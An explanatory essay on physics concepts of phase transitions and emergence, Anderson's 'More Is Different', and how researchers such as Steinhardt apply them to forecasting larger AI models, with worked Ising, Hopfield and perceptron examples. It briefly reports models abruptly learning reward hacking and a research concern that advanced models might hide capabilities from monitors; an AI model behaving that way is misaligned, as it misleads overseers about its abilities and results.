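# Phase transitions and "more is different": physics analogies in machine learning

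## What do "more is different" and "phase transition" mean in physics?

A phase transition is a change between two kinds of collective behaviour in a large system, such as water freezing or iron losing its magnetism when heated. Physicists study these changes with statistical mechanics, which derives the properties of bulk matter from the probabilities of its microscopic arrangements. The slogan "more is different" comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972), which argued that a large collection of simple parts can behave in ways that need new concepts that make no sense for a single part. Artificial intelligence researchers have since adopted both the slogan and the physics, mostly to argue about what larger AI models will do.

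### Anderson's argument

Anderson was defending his own field, the physics of solids. Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which searches for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena using known laws. A leader in materials science then used this division to tell colleagues that their field had few or no fundamental problems left. Anderson agreed that solids obey known laws, but he disagreed that this left so few fundamental problems to solve.

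Anderson fully accepted reductionism, the premise that all ordinary matter, including brains and bodies, obeys one set of simple laws. He rejected what he called the "constructionist" hypothesis, the idea that someone who has the laws can start from them and rebuild the behaviour of everything else. Finding that a thing is made only of known particles does not mean we can predict the thing from those particles. He arranged the sciences in a ladder, with chemistry resting on many-body physics, molecular biology on chemistry, and so on up to the social sciences. The entities on each rung obey the laws of the rung below, but each rung needs its own concepts, and he thought the research needed to find them was just as fundamental. The basic laws stay the same from rung to rung. Anderson did not mean that different ones take over at large sizes, as general relativity does for the cosmos.

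Anderson's best historical evidence was superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold metals. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed about 30 years before anyone explained it. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a long survey of the subject, adds that theorists failed to predict most of the new states of matter that experimenters have found. They did predict some, including topological insulators and Bose–Einstein condensates in dilute gases, but in each case they started from a simplified model rather than the full equations for a particular material. This record supports Anderson on what physicists can do in practice, but it can't settle whether a being with unlimited computing power would face the same limits.

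### Broken symmetry

Anderson also had a mechanism for the levels of science he knew best. A system has a symmetry when it looks the same from different viewpoints, for instance in a mirror. Quantum mechanics implies that a truly stationary state, one that never changes, must have the same symmetry as the laws that govern it. Anderson asked how well this rule holds as systems get bigger.

Anderson began with ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen end carries negative charge, so the pyramid has an electric dipole moment. Symmetry forbids a dipole moment only in a stationary state, and the pyramid is not one. The nitrogen atom tunnels back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens, turning the molecule inside out about 30 billion times a second. The stationary state is an equal mixture of both pyramids and has no dipole moment.

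Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape as ammonia and twice the weight, and it inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had yet measured inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, although theory implies that it would happen in a reasonable time. The sugar molecules that living things make, which have about 40 atoms, all spiral the same way and never invert. Anderson described the symmetry laws as "not repealed, but broken", because the laws still hold but the symmetry no longer helps describe the molecule.

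The effect also occurs in crystals, without any living organism. Some crystals have a net electric moment in every cell. The state with the opposite moment has the same energy, but the crystal is so large that no thermal or quantum fluctuation would reverse the moment within the age of the universe. The crystal therefore stays in one of the two states, and that state determines its behaviour.

Size also affects which concepts apply exactly. Three, four or ten particles whirling around each other have no definite shape, and "football-shaped" is an exact description only of a body with infinitely many particles. Physicists nonetheless found that some atomic nuclei have roughly the same pattern of energy levels as a rotating football, and concluded that those nuclei were approaching large-scale behaviour without reaching it. To derive this behaviour from the basic laws with a computer, Anderson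 wrote, one would first have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite system.

Broken symmetry also gives a body new properties. Its parts are fixed in relation to one another, so it responds as a whole. For example, pushing one face of a solid moves the opposite face. This kind of rigidity is not defined for a single atom.

Anderson was doubtful that these ideas extend far outside physics. Near the end of the essay, he acknowledged that there may be no useful parallel between complexity in simple many-body physics and complexity in biology or culture. Nearly two decades later, in *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) welcomed the new science of complexity but feared that it might turn out like earlier general theories, which he thought were well meant but premature. He wanted specific, testable mechanisms and did not want subjects to be forced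 together.

### The vocabulary of phase transitions

Boiling water illustrates most of the terms. The control parameter is the quantity an experimenter varies, here the temperature. The order parameter is a measured quantity that takes clearly different values in the two phases, here the density. When water boils at 100 °C and ordinary pressure, its density drops about 1,600-fold. A transition in which the order parameter jumps like this is called first-order.

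The jump shrinks as pressure rises and disappears at the critical point, near 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. The transition there is continuous, meaning that the order parameter changes without a jump but its rate of change is singular (infinite, in the simplest cases). There is no transition beyond the critical point, so water can go from liquid to vapour around that point without crossing one, as Kadanoff (2009) points out in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. Its density may still change quickly along such a path. A rapid change like this is called a crossover if it stays smooth however large the system becomes.

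The words "however large" are essential because physicists define a phase transition in the thermodynamic limit, an idealisation in which the number of parts goes to infinity. The change is mathematically sharp only in that limit.

### A magnet, worked through

The standard example is the Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz devised in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising solved in one dimension. The model is a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way, and heat flips spins at random. The order parameter is the magnetisation m, the average spin. It is 0 when ups and downs balance and 1 when every spin points up.

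Working out m exactly is hard, because every spin depends on its neighbours, and they in turn depend on theirs. Mean-field theory gets around this with an approximation, which Kadanoff derives in two steps. Take first a single spin in a magnetic field of strength h, measured relative to the temperature. Statistical mechanics gives it odds of e^h to e^(−h) of pointing along the field, so its average is tanh h, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Now remove the outside field and let the neighbours supply one, replacing their fluctuating values with their average, m. The field on each spin is then m multiplied by a constant that grows as the temperature T falls. Writing that constant as Tc/T gives

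m = tanh(m·Tc/T).

The magnetisation m appears on both sides of the equation because each spin helps produce the field that aligns the others. A value of m is a solution if the field it creates produces the same m.

The solutions are the points where the curve tanh(m·Tc/T) meets the straight line m. At the origin the curve has slope Tc/T. Above the temperature Tc this slope is less than 1, so the curve starts below the line and stays below it, and the only solution is m = 0. Below Tc the curve starts out steeper than the line, but it can never rise above 1, so the line must cross it again. This gives two new solutions, one positive and one negative, of equal size. The solution m = 0 still exists but has a higher free energy than the new ones. A system in equilibrium minimises its free energy, so the magnet does not stay at m = 0. A tiny stray field usually determines whether the magnetisation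 points up or down.

| Temperature | Magnetisation m (positive solution) |
|---|---|
| above Tc | 0 |
| 0.999 Tc | 0.055 |
| 0.99 Tc | 0.17 |
| 0.9 Tc | 0.53 |
| 0.5 Tc | 0.96 |

The magnetisation m in the table grows without a jump as the magnet cools, and it grows fastest just below Tc. Cooling by a thousandth of Tc produces about a third of the magnetisation that cooling by a hundredth does. Just below Tc, tanh x is close to x − x³/3, so the equation gives m ≈ √(3(1 − T/Tc)). This falls to zero at Tc, which makes the transition continuous, but its slope there is infinite, which is why the first bit of cooling has such a large effect. The same magnet also has a first-order transition. If it is held at 0.5 Tc while an external field is swept through zero, m jumps from −0.96 to +0.96.

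The mean-field equation is wrong for a one-dimensional chain of spins. It gives a transition where none exists, because at any temperature above absolute zero a few chance breaks in the chain destroy the overall alignment. A square grid does have a transition, but at a temperature of about 2.3 times the coupling energy between neighbours, where the mean-field value is 4. The magnetisation on the grid also grows as the 1/8 power of the distance from Tc, not as the square root that the mean-field equation gives.

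These powers are called critical exponents, and they show universality, which means that systems with different parts can behave the same way near a continuous transition. McKenzie notes that the exponents of the Ising model do not depend on the strength of the coupling, the spacing of the grid or small extra interactions, and that fluids near their critical points and certain alloys have the same exponents as the three-dimensional model. This happens because the correlation length, the distance over which spins vary together, becomes infinite at the critical point, and atomic detail stops mattering. A few coarse-grained variables, each an average over many spins, are then enough to predict the behaviour. Some details still matter after the averaging, above all the number of dimensions. Universality is a result about behaviour near continuous transitions, so it gives no reason to expect that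 two abrupt changes, picked at random from different fields, have anything in common.

### Why a finite magnet has no exact singularity

Every equilibrium property of the magnet follows from its partition function, a sum with one exponential term for each arrangement of the spins. Ten spins have 1,024 arrangements, so the sum has 1,024 terms. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and field, so any finite sum of them is also positive and smooth. The free energy is calculated from the logarithm of this sum, so it is smooth too. Kadanoff stresses that this holds for any finite number of spins, and that only an infinite sum can produce a true singularity. At a meeting in 1937, physicists could not agree whether the partition function could account for a sharp transition at all, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

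In a finite magnet in exactly zero field, flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so up and down are equally likely and the average magnetisation is zero at every temperature. Physicists recover the magnetised state by letting the number of spins go to infinity first and only then reducing the field to zero, as Sakthivadivel (2021) explains in *Magnetisation and mean field theory in the Ising model*. In the opposite order, the answer is always zero. Given enough time, a small magnet switches between the two states and its magnetisation averages to zero, while a large one stays stuck in one of them. Anderson's ammonia molecule behaves like the small magnet.

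In a finite magnet, the magnetisation changes steeply but smoothly as the field crosses zero. Below Tc, a magnet of N spins in a weak field h has an average magnetisation of roughly m·tanh(N·m·h), so most of the reversal takes place within a field of about 1/(N·m) on either side of zero. For 100 spins at half of Tc, that is about 0.01. For the 10²⁰ or more spins in a visible speck of iron, it is far too small to measure. Strictly, the iron therefore has no phase transition, but treating it as infinite is an excellent approximation for practical purposes. Philosophers still argue about what the infinite limit means for finite things.

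If N spins do not interact, their average is tanh h whether N is one, a hundred or 10²⁰, so the curve does not get steeper as the system grows. This kind of smooth change is called a crossover. A single measured curve may look much the same for a crossover and a phase transition, so physicists compare systems of several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling.

### Weak and strong emergence

A system of many parts shows emergence when its behaviour is best described by concepts that do not apply to the parts, such as rigidity or the magnetisation of a whole block. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if no one could deduce it from the facts about the parts even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern them. His example of weak emergence is a cellular automaton, a grid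 of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Few people would guess from the rules that moving patterns called gliders appear in the grid, but anyone can derive them by running the rules.

Strong emergence would require new basic laws of nature, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* similarly treats weak emergence, but not strong emergence, as compatible with the view that physical facts fix everything. Scientists nearly always mean the weak kind, according to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025). Anderson's examples are also of weak emergence, since he accepted reductionism from the start.

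Including "unexpected" in the definition of emergence makes it depend on the observer. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, leave surprise and novelty out of their classification, and find novelty vague. McKenzie defines emergence by novelty alone, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Chalmers had already objected to definitions of this kind because they would include filing cabinets and decks of cards. Requiring concepts that are useful for describing the system is narrower, though it still leaves room for judgement about which description is best.

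On this understanding, Anderson's thesis requires neither suddenness nor surprise. The pressure, temperature and flow of a gas are properties of many molecules together, and the equations of fluid dynamics predict the flow without tracking any single molecule. But a gas does not begin to have a pressure at any particular number of molecules. The concept gradually becomes more exact as molecules are added, because relative fluctuations in quantities such as the energy usually shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of molecules (Scardecchia, 2025, *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*). These fluctuations are around 10 per cent for a hundred molecules and 0.1 per cent for a million.

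McKenzie argues that liquid and gas do not differ in kind, even though water's density jumps when it boils, because a smooth path connects the two states. He also lists materials, such as glasses, that gain new properties as they cool through a smooth crossover. Anderson's remarks suggest that new properties need not be surprising either, since he noted that people had worked out the regularity of crystals in the mid-nineteenth century without complicated reasoning.

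His wording gives the other reading some support. He wrote that a crystal displays its new symmetry "suddenly and unpredictably", and sharp transitions are central to his account of broken symmetry. But broken symmetry was the mechanism he could explain in detail, and his broader claim that each level of organisation needs its own concepts does not depend on broken symmetry.

### Terms from machine learning

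A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of them or more. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the training loss, a measure of error on the training examples. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. The loss on a single prediction is 0 if p is 1, and about 1.39 if p is one in four.

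Physicists can usually count the parts of a system, but it is less clear what "more" refers to in a language model. McKenzie lists the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the run time as possible meanings of size. In machine learning, "scale" can mean model size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training. These often grow together, but they are different control parameters.

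The best-known regularity about scale concerns the loss. When developers train a series of ever larger models, with enough data and computation for each, the loss falls along a smooth curve, approximately

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters and the other symbols are constants fitted to the measurements. This is a scaling law. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a second term about a fifth smaller, and the next tenfold increase would take off another fifth of what was left. The formula contains no critical value of N. At every size the loss has a finite slope, and nothing in the curve corresponds to Tc.

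## What is inferred from the analogy about larger AI models?

Researchers applied the physics of large systems to computation decades before anyone fitted a scaling law to a language model. Their claims were narrower than the later slogan, and they usually specified which quantity had to change for a transition to occur.

### Early borrowings

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether many simple neurons could compute collectively, much as atoms together produce magnetic domains. Each unit in his network is either on or off. It adds up the signals from the units connected to it and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. If the connections are symmetric, the network has an energy that never rises when a unit updates, so it settles into a local minimum. Hopfield noted that this symmetric case is equivalent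 to an Ising model.

He set the connections so that the minima fell at the patterns he wanted to store. The network then works as a memory that recovers a whole item from a damaged piece, such as a bibliographic reference from a fragment that misspells the author's name. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85 per cent of random starting states settled into a stored pattern or its mirror image.

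Hopfield used "emergent" to mean collective. A stored memory belongs to the whole set of connections, not to any single unit. He did not argue that memory appears suddenly at some critical number of units. His runs with 100 units looked qualitatively like those with 30, and the storage limit he found is on the number of patterns per unit.

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg predicted sudden changes in AI systems in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987). Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, describes their simplest model, a tree in which one process triggers others, which trigger more. If each process triggers z others on average, the expected total number of processes is 1 + z + z² + …, which equals 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. The control parameter is z, and its critical value is 1. A tree with d levels has a finite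 expected total, (1 − z^d)/(1 − z), or d when z is 1.

| Average branching z | 10 levels | 100 levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 16 | about 138,000 | infinite |

Adding levels makes the change at z = 1 sharper, as in a finite magnet, but does not by itself move a tree across the transition. A tree with z = 0.9 averages no more than ten processes, however many levels it has.

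Huberman and Hogg applied this to search, where a program looks for a goal at the bottom of a tree of options and uses a rule of thumb to discard bad branches. If every node has ten branches and the rule lets through 9 per cent of the wrong ones, z is 0.9 and the program examines about five nodes per level of depth. At 11 per cent, z is 1.1 and the work grows exponentially with depth. Luu also describes simulations of 100-node networks whose nodes pass activity to their neighbours. Activity spread widely once the average number of links per node passed the predicted critical value, although the change was less sharp because the networks were small.

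The 1987 forecast was broader than these models. According to *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), the forecast was that AI systems would undergo sudden transitions once their connectivity passed a critical value, and that this would change their behaviour as they grew to, say, millions of processors. The part about search held up well. *Using Deep Structure to Locate Hard Problems* (Williams and Hogg, 1992) lists the 1987 paper among three that predicted abrupt changes in the amount of computation needed before experimenters observed them, and Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported in 1991 that for many types of problem the hard cases lie at such transitions. Luu is less impressed, because the models closely resemble random graphs and other systems that physicists and mathematicians already knew to have transitions. None of these results involves a system that learns from data.

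### Steinhardt's argument

The best-known version of the argument about larger AI models is Jacob Steinhardt's January 2022 blog post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, which starts from Anderson's slogan and gives examples. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, produces a nuclear reaction. Small molecules can't usefully encode information, but DNA can encode a genome. A single water molecule isn't wet. Ten thousand cars might cross a stretch of highway in 15 minutes, while twenty thousand at once could take over an hour. In small populations nearly everyone had to farm or hunt, but larger ones could support specialists.

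Steinhardt noticed that uranium has a sharp threshold, whereas specialisation grows gradually with population. He therefore used "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale, and "phase transition" for sharp ones. His use of "phase transition" is looser than the one in physics, since it doesn't require an infinite limit or a comparison of systems of different sizes.

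Uranium is also a good example because its chain reaction is a branching process like the one Huberman and Hogg used. A splitting nucleus releases neutrons that may split further nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface, and z stays below 1. A larger lump loses proportionally fewer, so z rises. More uranium makes a sharp difference because it moves z, the control parameter, past its critical value. Predicting a similar threshold in an AI model would require knowing which quantity corresponds to z and how it depends on size.

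Steinhardt then listed four shifts in machine learning.

| Shift | What grew | What changed | His date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Affordable data storage | Learning from data became a dominant approach to AI | about 1995 |
| Compute | Computation and data | Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods | about 2015 |
| Few-shot learning | Model size and training data | A language model could do a new task from a few examples in its prompt | 2020 |
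| Grokking | Training time | A network generalised long after it had memorised its training examples | 2021 |

He pointed out that a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988. Few-shot learning appeared in OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 without explicit training for it. Among the GPT-3 models, the score on one translation test rose from 5 to 25 out of 100 as model size increased from 100 million to 400 million parameters.

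In 2021, Power and colleagues gave the name "grokking" to a delayed improvement they saw in networks learning small logic and arithmetic problems. After 1,000 training steps, the networks had perfect accuracy on the training examples and near-zero accuracy on new ones. Accuracy on new examples began to rise after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by one million. Steinhardt called the rise sudden. It looks sudden on the logarithmic axis that researchers usually use for training time, but on a linear axis it could take up most of the run.

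He also gave examples he thought less clear-cut. In one, larger models abruptly began "reward hacking", which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure used to train them.

Steinhardt contrasted an "Engineering" worldview, which extrapolates measured trends and which most machine learning researchers favour, with a "Philosophy" worldview, which relies more on thought experiments. One of those trends, he argued, is that emergent behaviour is becoming more common. The gaps between his four dates shrink from roughly 20 years to 5 years to 1 year. He concluded that someone who trusts trends should expect them to break more and more often, which makes pure extrapolation "self-defeating" as a way to predict the future.

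### Premises and conclusions

Steinhardt's argument seems to need the following premises, though he did not set it out formally. The second comes from an appendix to his series, *More Is Different for AI*, and he did not state the fourth.

1. In many fields, large increases in quantity have produced qualitative change.
2. Machine learning is similar enough to those fields for the pattern to carry over.
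3. Machine learning has already changed qualitatively as storage, computation, data, model size and training time grew.
4. These quantities will keep growing.
5. Many of the past changes were sharp, and earlier trends gave no warning of them.
6. The changes are arriving more often.

People draw at least three different conclusions from premises like these, and the conclusions are easy to run together.

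| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Larger models will need new concepts | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Larger models will show new behaviours | 3 and 4, with 1 and 2 as support |
| The new behaviours will come suddenly and unforeseen | 3, 4 and 5, and a further premise that future changes will resemble the sharp ones |

The conclusion that larger models need new concepts to describe them is the closest to Anderson's argument, and it is modest. Describing Hopfield's network already requires the concept of a stored memory, which makes no sense for a single unit, and this is true without any change at a particular size. The conclusion that larger models have new behaviours is stronger, because a larger model might need a new description and still do only what smaller ones do, with fewer errors. The strongest conclusion is about sudden changes, and premise 6 adds that these are frequent, not just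 possible.

That strongest conclusion also combines suddenness and unpredictability, which often occur separately. Water boils suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer and a barometer can predict when it will. A smooth change can surprise people if nobody measured it. A steep graph of a new ability therefore can't establish that the ability will be unforeseen. That would require showing that no quantity measured in smaller models could be used to predict it.

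Later writers sometimes skip these steps. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Anderson's thesis "legitimizes the expectation" that large neural systems may reorganise abruptly and in ways that nobody could predict from single neurons. His thesis supports the claim about unpredictability, but it gives no reason to expect abruptness, because collective properties can emerge gradually, as pressure and temperature do when molecules are added to a gas.

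In an online comment, Steinhardt wrote that it was still unclear whether phase transitions happen in practice in large-scale systems. He suggested that once a system is big and complex enough, it may be hard for any single factor to dominate, and changes may become smoother, but he thought it could go either way.

### Do the four shifts support the argument?

The four shifts are different kinds of change. The storage and compute shifts took place across a research field over decades, as people abandoned one family of methods for another. Grokking happens within a single training run, in a network whose size never changes. The conclusion is about a series of similar models that behave differently as they get larger, and only few-shot learning is an example of that. Even there, GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in training data as well as size.

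This matters most for the claim that shifts are speeding up. A rate makes sense for repeated events of one kind, such as earthquakes on a fault. The intervals between a fall in disk prices, a change of fashion among researchers and a discovery about toy arithmetic problems do not measure the rate of any one process. The dates are also imprecise. Machine learning became a dominant approach over the 1980s and 1990s, so "about 1995" could as easily be 1990.

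A qualitative change in a field doesn't require a sharp change in any system. Steinhardt noted that simpler algorithms tend to beat deep learning when data and computation are scarce and lose to it when they are plentiful. Suppose the simpler method's error falls slowly as data grows, while the neural network's error starts higher but falls faster. The curves eventually cross and researchers switch methods, even though neither curve changes abruptly. Someone who extrapolated both curves could have predicted the switch, so a case like this supports trend extrapolation.

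Steinhardt anticipated part of the criticism in a footnote, where he said that his list probably suffered from selection bias and recency effects. Recency is a particular problem because people still remember the small surprises of 2021 but have forgotten most of those from 1995. He predicted that his point would hold for a carefully compiled list, and offered to bet any reader that there would be more phase transitions in the future. Such a bet would need an agreed test for what counts as a phase transition, and "sharp" is too vague to be one.

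In his appendix he conceded that extrapolating from four data points is "pretty sketchy", so he looked to other sciences for a prior expectation. He found qualitative change with scale in physics, economics and computing, and most of all in biology, which he considered the closest parallel to machine learning because both study complex objects shaped by optimisation. For example, haemoglobin, which was shaped by evolution, carries oxygen efficiently because it has a response curve that small molecules can't have. This prior changed his views about as much as the four historical examples combined.

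The survey makes qualitative change look common, which supports the claim that larger models will show new behaviours. It is weaker support for the claim that these behaviours will appear suddenly, because many of its examples are gradual. A search for cases of "more is different" will also miss cases in which growth brought no qualitative change. The biological examples often compare finished designs, such as a small molecule and a protein, rather than following one system as it grows.

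A commenter objected to the post's contrast between "Philosophy" and "Engineering". The commenter wrote that all of Steinhardt's evidence for phase transitions came from engineering, and that it showed at most that such transitions are hard to predict, not that philosophy predicts them any better. Steinhardt replied that he thought neither approach inferior. He believed the default in machine learning was about 95 per cent empiricism and 5 per cent philosophy, and he recommended something closer to an even split, though he put himself at 70–30 in favour of empiricism because he loves data.

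The objection seems right, since the post gives no example of someone using a thought experiment to predict a shift that trends had not indicated. But Steinhardt's practical advice doesn't depend on thought experiments predicting better than trends. If trends sometimes break, it is reasonable to consider failures that no trend yet shows. In the rest of his series, he argues that future systems will have "weird failure modes" that existing ones lack, and also that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones. He called the second point his biggest disagreement with the Philosophy view.

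### Emergence as a safety concern

AI safety researchers were already using the word "emergence" in several senses before Steinhardt's post. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) uses it to mean that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In this sense, nearly everything a neural network of any size does is emergent. The paper's main example is again few-shot learning from a prompt, which GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could do although nobody had specifically trained it to or expected that it would.

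Their safety concern does not depend on a phase transition. Developers adapt one large model to many uses, and every adapted version inherits that model's flaws. If the original model's behaviour was not explicitly designed, nobody has a full list of those flaws. Steinhardt moved towards this meaning of emergence a week after his first post. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, he described emergent behaviour as new capabilities that nobody explicitly designed or intended and that appear simply as a result of scaling.

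*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), an earlier research agenda that Steinhardt co-wrote, says that machine learning systems often show "spontaneously emergent capabilities", as self-organising systems do. One of its examples is GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared with scale. Another, which has nothing to do with scale, is an ability that a model already had at release but that users discovered later. The model linked images with text, and users found that they could get much better pictures by adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video game engine) to their requests.

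To find abilities that nobody has yet noticed in an existing model, developers need to test it more thoroughly, but they need to forecast abilities that will first appear in a larger model, because testing today's model won't reveal those directly. Hendrycks and colleagues called for large research groups to scan models for hazardous capabilities that no one had yet observed, and for methods of extrapolating future ones. They were particularly worried that advanced models might learn to hide their capabilities from the people monitoring them.

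In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) contrasted the smooth fall in loss as models grow with abrupt gains on particular tasks. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. They argued that if harmless abilities can appear this abruptly, harmful ones may too, and smaller models would give little warning.

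Ganguli and colleagues compared the contrast to weather, since a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Averaging explains how a smooth loss curve can coexist with jumps in particular skills. Suppose one token (a word or piece of a word) in a million belongs to an addition problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The average loss then falls by only 0.000005, which is too little to see on a graph. But a smooth curve is not evidence that such jumps occur, and Ganguli and colleagues said it was unclear when or why they do. The addition scores also do not show how abrupt the gain in addition was, because there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. In June 2022 Wei and colleagues collected many more such cases and defined an "emergent ability" as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

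*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of AI models, warns that phase transitions undermine forecasts of what a model will learn. If a capability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. But the review uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, including gradual shifts, many of which could be caught by repeated tests during training. The warning applies only to shifts that are fast compared with the interval between tests.

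### "Just next-token prediction"

By 2026, Anderson's essay was also used in arguments about whether to take current models seriously. Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, and critics often dismiss them as "just next-token prediction". Stephen Turner (2026), in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, replied that a person is "just" a collection of atoms in the same sense. Both descriptions are accurate but leave out what is interesting. Turner cited Anderson for the point that each level of complexity brings its own concepts, and the physicist Sean Carroll for the idea that a higher-level theory can have its own vocabulary and still be compatible with the theory below it.

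This argument uses only the modest conclusion about concepts. It doesn't depend on a threshold or on surprise, and it would work equally well for a model that was never made larger again. It is a good reply to the claim that describing a system's mechanism settles what the system can do, but it does not establish which higher-level concepts fit a language model. A weather simulation is "just arithmetic", but "storm" usefully describes some of what happens in it, while "intention" does not. Whether "reasoning" or "belief" is useful for describing a language model depends on how well those words help us predict its behaviour.

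## Where can a phase transition in learning be derived?

Some simple models of learning have phase transitions in the full physical sense, meaning that the change is sharp in the limit of infinitely many parts. Physicists derived the best-known examples between 1985 and 1990, using the theory of spin glasses, which are magnets whose spins act on each other with random strengths. The models are far simpler than a language model, which makes it possible to see why learning is sudden in some cases and gradual in others.

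### How much a Hopfield network can remember

A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between its N units. Each pattern is a random list of N values, each +1 or −1. The strength of the connection between two units is the product of their values in each pattern, summed over all patterns and divided by N. The control parameter is the load α, the number of patterns divided by N. The order parameter is the overlap m between a stored pattern and the state the network settles into after starting near that pattern. An overlap of 1 is perfect recall, and 0 is no recall.

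Suppose the network starts at a stored pattern. The input to each unit then has two parts, a signal of size 1 that pushes the unit towards its correct value and noise of typical size √α from the other patterns. At α = 0.138 the noise is typically about 0.37 and outweighs the signal in only about 0.4 per cent of the units. But when those units flip, the signal weakens and more units flip. Below a critical load this process stops after a few errors, but above it the errors spread until the pattern is lost.

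Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated the critical load in 1985. Their main equation, which Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, compares with the one for a magnet, is

m = average over z of tanh((m + z√(αr))/T).

Here T is the amount of randomness in the units' updates, z is a random number from a bell curve, and r measures the interference from other patterns and has its own equation. With a single pattern in a large network, α is practically zero and the equation becomes m = tanh(m/T), the equation for the mean-field magnet with Tc = 1. With many patterns and no randomness in the updates, a solution with m above zero exists only up to α ≈ 0.138. At that value m is still about 0.97, so fewer than 2 per cent of the units are wrong, but just beyond it m drops to zero. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* defines the network's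 storage capacity as the value of α at which this drop occurs.

Later calculations changed the figure only slightly, first to 0.144 and then to 0.1382, according to *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*. Rigorous proofs took longer. *The Retrieval Phase of the Hopfield Model* mentions one showing that the patterns have separate stable states at low temperature, but only for very small loads.

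A network of 1,000 units can store about 138 patterns, and one of 10,000 units about 1,380. Adding units at a constant load makes the collapse sharper but does not cause it. Adding units without adding patterns lowers the load and moves the network further from collapse. Capacity also depends on the network's design. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) describes variants that store exponentially many patterns, one of which is related to the transformer, the architecture of today's language models.

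At the higher loads in its working range, the network is not in equilibrium when it recalls a pattern. The recall states are only local minima of the free energy, and other states have lower values. Recall still works because the network starts near a pattern and stays there. Considering only the lowest free energy would therefore underestimate how much the network can remember.

### How many examples a perceptron can fit

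Hopfield's recipe is only one way to set the connections. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns a network of this type could store with the best possible connections. The connections into each unit can be chosen separately, so the problem reduces to one about a single unit. That unit is a perceptron, which outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its N inputs. The question is whether one set of weights can correctly label all of αN random patterns, each assigned +1 or −1 by coin toss.

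For weights that can take any value, the answer follows from a counting formula that the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli found in 1852. Of the 2^P ways to label P inputs, a perceptron can produce

C = 2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Dividing this total by 2^P gives the chance that random labels can be fitted.

| Weights N | 1.8 examples per weight | 2 examples per weight | 2.2 examples per weight |
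|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 50% | 0.001% |

The chance is exactly one half at two examples per weight for every N. The change around that point gets steeper as N grows and becomes a step in the infinite limit. This dependence on N is finite-size scaling, and here an exact formula describes it.

Gardner reached the same capacity of 2 by calculating the volume of the weight settings that fit the examples and finding where it shrinks to zero. Her method also works when the counting formula does not apply, for example when each weight must be +1 or −1. There are then 2^N possible settings, and each random example rules out half of them on average. The average number left is 2^(N(1−α)), which suggests a capacity of 1, but the true capacity is about 0.833. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted this value in 1989, and mathematicians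 have since proved it correct (Li and Schoenbach, 2026, *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*).

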